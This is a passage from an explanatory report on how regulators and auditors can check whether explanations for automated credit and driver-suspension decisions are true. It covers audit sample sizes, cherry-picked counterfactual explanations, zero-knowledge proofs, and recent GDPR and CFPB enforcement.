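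1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here γ is the permitted error rate, ε₁ is the tolerance around that rate, and ε₂ is the tolerance in the estimated share of bad explanations. If the permitted error rate is 10% and explanations with error rates between 9% and 11% can be classed as either good or bad, then γ and ε₁ are both 0.1 and the second term is 10,000/λ. Without constants and logarithms, this term comes to 200,000 cases if every explanation covers at least 5% of customers, and 10 billion if the narrowest covers one in a million.

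Explanations of models with many features can cover even fewer people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model's decision alternates from one sphere to the next. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either fails for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this limit is about one person in 1.2 billion.

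Auditing may be easier on real credit data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable on tables with few features. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP values don't come with a region or a rule that applies to other people. A customer who received "income: −8, missed payments: −18" could compare letters with thousands of other customers and still have no straightforward way to refute the numbers.

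### Running the model

The rarity of cases no longer matters if auditors can choose which ones to run. To check an anchor, an auditor can generate 300 realistic cases at random from its region. If the model refuses them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model would approve fewer than about 1% of such cases, whether the region covers 5% of customers or one in a million.

A regulator could check a whole bank by drawing 300 of its refusal letters at random and rerunning the model on every change they mention. If 1% of the bank's letters were false, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. With two changes per letter, the test takes 600 runs, which require very little computing for boosted trees. The test works only if the bank runs it on the version of the model that made each decision.

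Bordt and colleagues object that an examiner who can run the model no longer needs the explanations, and should test the decisions directly for problems such as discrimination. This makes sense for an examiner, who can change an applicant's recorded sex and see whether the decision changes. But applicants can't run the model, and some will spend years following the advice in their letters, so someone should check that the advice is true.

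### Selective explanations

Cherry-picked explanations are difficult to detect even with access to the model, the code and the data. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best available one under the ranking that a lender is supposed to follow. In their example, a lender tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. The lender had stated a preference for explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have told her that instead.

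One simulated audit used census data about income. A program produced ten candidate counterfactuals for each person, and the simulated company avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the model, the code and the company's stated ranking. When the company claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, checking ten people was enough to show that it hadn't always done so. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, checking the first ten people found no violations, but eight of the first 100 explanations were worse than an available alternative.

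At a rate of 8%, a random sample of ten people would miss the selection 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At a rate of 1%, the auditor would need 299. These figures hold only if the auditor can recreate all the candidates for each person.

Many search programs use random numbers, so an auditor who doesn't have the starting values, called seeds, can't recreate the exact search. The auditor might instead look for signs of selection in the average quality of the explanations. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, one with and one without the restriction on sensitive features, and averaged each run over 500 people. In 25 pairs, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes than the unrestricted ones. A company that hides the role of sex can therefore appear to give better explanations than one that doesn't.

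An auditor who sees only the explanations will find it practically impossible to detect false ones without knowing something about the model. For example, a bank may claim to use a linear model, in which more income always pushes the score in the same direction. If its letters show that a higher income would have helped women and a lower income would have helped men, the claim must be false.

It is far easier to test whether a model uses an applicant's sex directly than to test how the bank selected its explanations. For 10,000 applicants, changing only the recorded sex takes 10,000 extra runs, and the result doesn't depend on which explanations the bank sent. The test can still miss discrimination through other features correlated with sex.

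### Fixing the procedure in advance

Hinns and colleagues see more promise in limiting a company's choices than in detecting selection afterwards. They want companies to disclose the full procedure, including settings, seeds and the number of model runs allowed for each search. Seeds could come from a list declared in advance. They also recommend that fields such as banking adopt shared standards for the search method and the ranking of counterfactuals.

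The trial rule for loan letters goes further because it requires the bank to state, for each feature, the smallest change to that feature alone that would reverse the refusal. If sex were a feature and changing it would reverse the refusal, the bank would have to say so. A list covering hundreds of features would be too long for a letter, but a regulator could require the letter to cover all protected characteristics and use a fixed rule to choose which other features to include.

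Rerunning the model is possible only if the bank has kept it. CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet lasted more than five years, and a bank may retrain its model many times in that period. It would have to archive every version, along with the applicant's data as the model received them. It could also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each version, which is a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The regulator could later confirm that the archived model is the original without having held a copy.

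A company can also prove that it followed a stated procedure without revealing its model. The technique, called a zero-knowledge proof, has three steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its model, which works like the fingerprint.
2. For each decision, it computes the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model by the stated procedure.
3. The applicant or regulator checks the proof with a short program and learns nothing else about the parameters.

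Chhavi Yadav and colleagues built such a system for LIME, called ExpProof, in 2025. For small neural networks on standard tabular datasets, creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 refusals would take 2,500 hours of computing, which a bank could afford. Proofs for large models take much longer. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that proving one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. If an explanation needed 5,000 runs, proving them one after another at that speed would take about 52 days.

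Such a proof doesn't improve the explanation. If the stated procedure is LIME with too wide a neighbourhood, the applicant receives misleading coefficients and a proof that the bank calculated them correctly. The proof also can't show that the applicant missed two payments, that the loan officer followed the score, or how many procedures the bank tried before committing to one.

### The Uber fine

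In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty so far under the GDPR. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to the authority, the software also permanently removed some drivers with persistently low ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

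The main finding was that Uber had made fully automated decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that received the original complaint, attributes this to the complete absence of human intervention. A regulator can establish that absence from how a company organises its work, without examining the reasons for any particular suspension.

The second finding was that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the board of European data protection authorities, cites Article 13 of the GDPR for this. That article covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data, whereas CK relied on Article 15. Neither the French notice nor the European summary mentions a test of whether an explanation was true. The case is strong evidence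 that a regulator can punish a company for telling people too little about automated decisions, but it doesn't show how a regulator would deal with a false explanation.

The fine may also be overturned, since Uber has appealed and no court has given a final judgment. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled or companies were contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

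### Explanations that authorities rejected

The outcome of several smaller cases did depend on the explanation given to customers. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to the database Enforcement Tracker. The bank's software had refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history. When he asked why, the bank replied with general information about its scoring, according to the law firm MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*. In September 2025, Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 over automated credit card refusals. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that this company had answered its customers with boilerplate.

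The most detailed judgment concerns SCHUFA, the German credit agency. A woman applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018, and SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which counted as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused her, although SCHUFA's records contained no missed payments or other negative entries. She complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which decided in 2020 that SCHUFA had explained enough. In late 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden disagreed and ordered the authority to act.

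A German court required SCHUFA to explain a woman's individual credit score instead of its scoring system in general. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank them by their influence on the score, and explain how changes to them would have altered the result. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk, but it may keep its formula secret. *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), from IHK Saarland, the state's chamber of commerce, adds that the authority can choose how to enforce this.

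Austria's data protection authority has issued a similar order. It gave a credit scorer four weeks to disclose the personal data and the mathematical and statistical principles behind a man's score, and to explain how much each input mattered. The privacy group noyb (2025) published the decision.

In the German cases, an official could tell that the explanation was too general by reading it. None of these accounts describes an authority rerunning a model to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A company that replaced its boilerplate with a specific but false letter might therefore pass the same inspection. In April 2025, a German court made such a letter harder to challenge by ruling that merely suspecting that a company's information is incomplete or inaccurate doesn't entitle a person to more (LG München II, 2025).

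### The American circulars

For three years, American lenders had official guidance that directly addressed the accuracy of explanations. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, stated that a lender can't use a complex model if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding its own model is no excuse. The CFPB also noted that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

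Under a second circular, from 2023, a lender could not tick the closest sample reason on the official forms if it didn't reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender lowered someone's credit limit because of what they bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. They had only interpreted existing law, so lenders still owe specific reasons under the statute and Regulation B, and borrowers can still sue. But no current federal document states that complexity is no defence or that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations. Even the circulars set no measurable test, such as how often the four listed reasons must match the four largest influences on the score.

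### Suppliers, secrets and expertise

The evidence for one refusal is often spread across several companies. In the SCHUFA case, the bank used a scorecard that SCHUFA had built for it from the bank's own records of past defaults, and combined the score with other information, such as income and debts. Neither company could explain the whole decision alone, because the bank could not explain the 85.96% score and SCHUFA could not explain how the bank used it. A regulator testing the explanation would need the archived versions of both systems. A bank that rents a language model from another company may be unable to keep the old version.

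A person can lose the right to an explanation because nobody has established that an automated decision was made about them. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling that had upheld an order against a credit agency. The lower court had found that a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in April 2019 and could automatically refuse payment by instalments, but it hadn't established that the company made any such decision about him. The higher court held that the possibility of an automatic refusal isn't enough. By then, more than five years had passed since the man first asked for information, and the dispute had not yet reached the question of whether an explanation was accurate.

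Courts also disagree about trade secrets. Munich's regional court accepted that an agency may keep its scoring algorithm confidential. Later the same month, Bayreuth's regional court (LG Bayreuth, 2025) ruled that trade secrets don't excuse an agency from explaining which data affected a score, how, and with what weight. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the authority or court can examine the disputed material, but the officials then have to understand it.

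Hesse's authority had accepted SCHUFA's general answers, but its mistake was about the law rather than the mathematics. Checking a model requires engineers as well as lawyers. PPC Land reports that the European board warned in July 2026 that a growing number of complaints, driven partly by AI, was stretching the authorities. The board asked for a legal basis for sharing information with regulators in other fields. For credit models, banking supervisors might be the most useful partners, since they already examine how banks estimate the risk of default.

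To prepare for such cases, the Dutch authority opened a consultation in April 2026 on a draft about the right to an explanation, including how trade secrets can limit that right. But only 0.03% of cases in the Netherlands between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to PPC Land. Companies may consider this when deciding how much to spend on accurate explanations.

### Enforcing something else

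Lawmakers could achieve some of the aims of an explanation duty by other means, which regulators would check differently.

| Duty | What a regulator can check | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explain each decision | Whether the stated changes work when the model runs again | True reasons that the company left out |
| Test the model | Error rates, and decisions when only sex or another feature changes | Wrong data or unusual circumstances in one person's case |
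| Provide human review | Whether reviewers have the authority, time and information to overrule the model | Whether reviewers correct the right decisions |
| Use an interpretable model | Whether the published calculation gives the recorded score | Whether the criteria are justified |

Model testing covers everyone, including people who never ask for an explanation. It also avoids arguments about baselines, because the tester compares decisions rather than attributions. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million over allegations that included failing to test its models for unfair outcomes. However, a model can pass every such test and still reject an applicant because a clerical error added a second missed payment to their record.

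Regulators can easily show that a company has no human review, as the Uber case suggests, but it is harder to show that a review is effective. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when necessary. A regulator could test this by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. Many reviews might fail this test, given how poorly people corrected models in the experiments on explanations.

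A right to human review also helps few people if they have to ask for it. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had this right. The right may become weaker, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to let companies decide by software alone in some situations even if a person could have made the decision.

Explanations would be easiest to check under a duty to use interpretable models. SCHUFA introduced an interpretable score in March 2026, replacing more than 250 possible factors with 12 criteria. Each criterion is worth a published number of points, and the points add up to the score. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can calculate it themselves. Anyone who gets a different total has found an error in the calculation or the data, without needing an auditor or a cryptographic proof.

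The old scores are still in use. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores have switched to the new score, and SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before switching. A lender can also feed the readable score into its own complex model, in which case the applicant understands one input but not the decision.

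Bordt and colleagues argue that a society unwilling to leave the company any discretion has to forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the company and the applicant have opposing interests. Some discretion would certainly remain. The three GAMs with different reasons for the same refusal showed that a bank can choose among equally accurate readable models, so it could pick the one whose reasons are easiest to defend, though the regulator would at least be able to read it.
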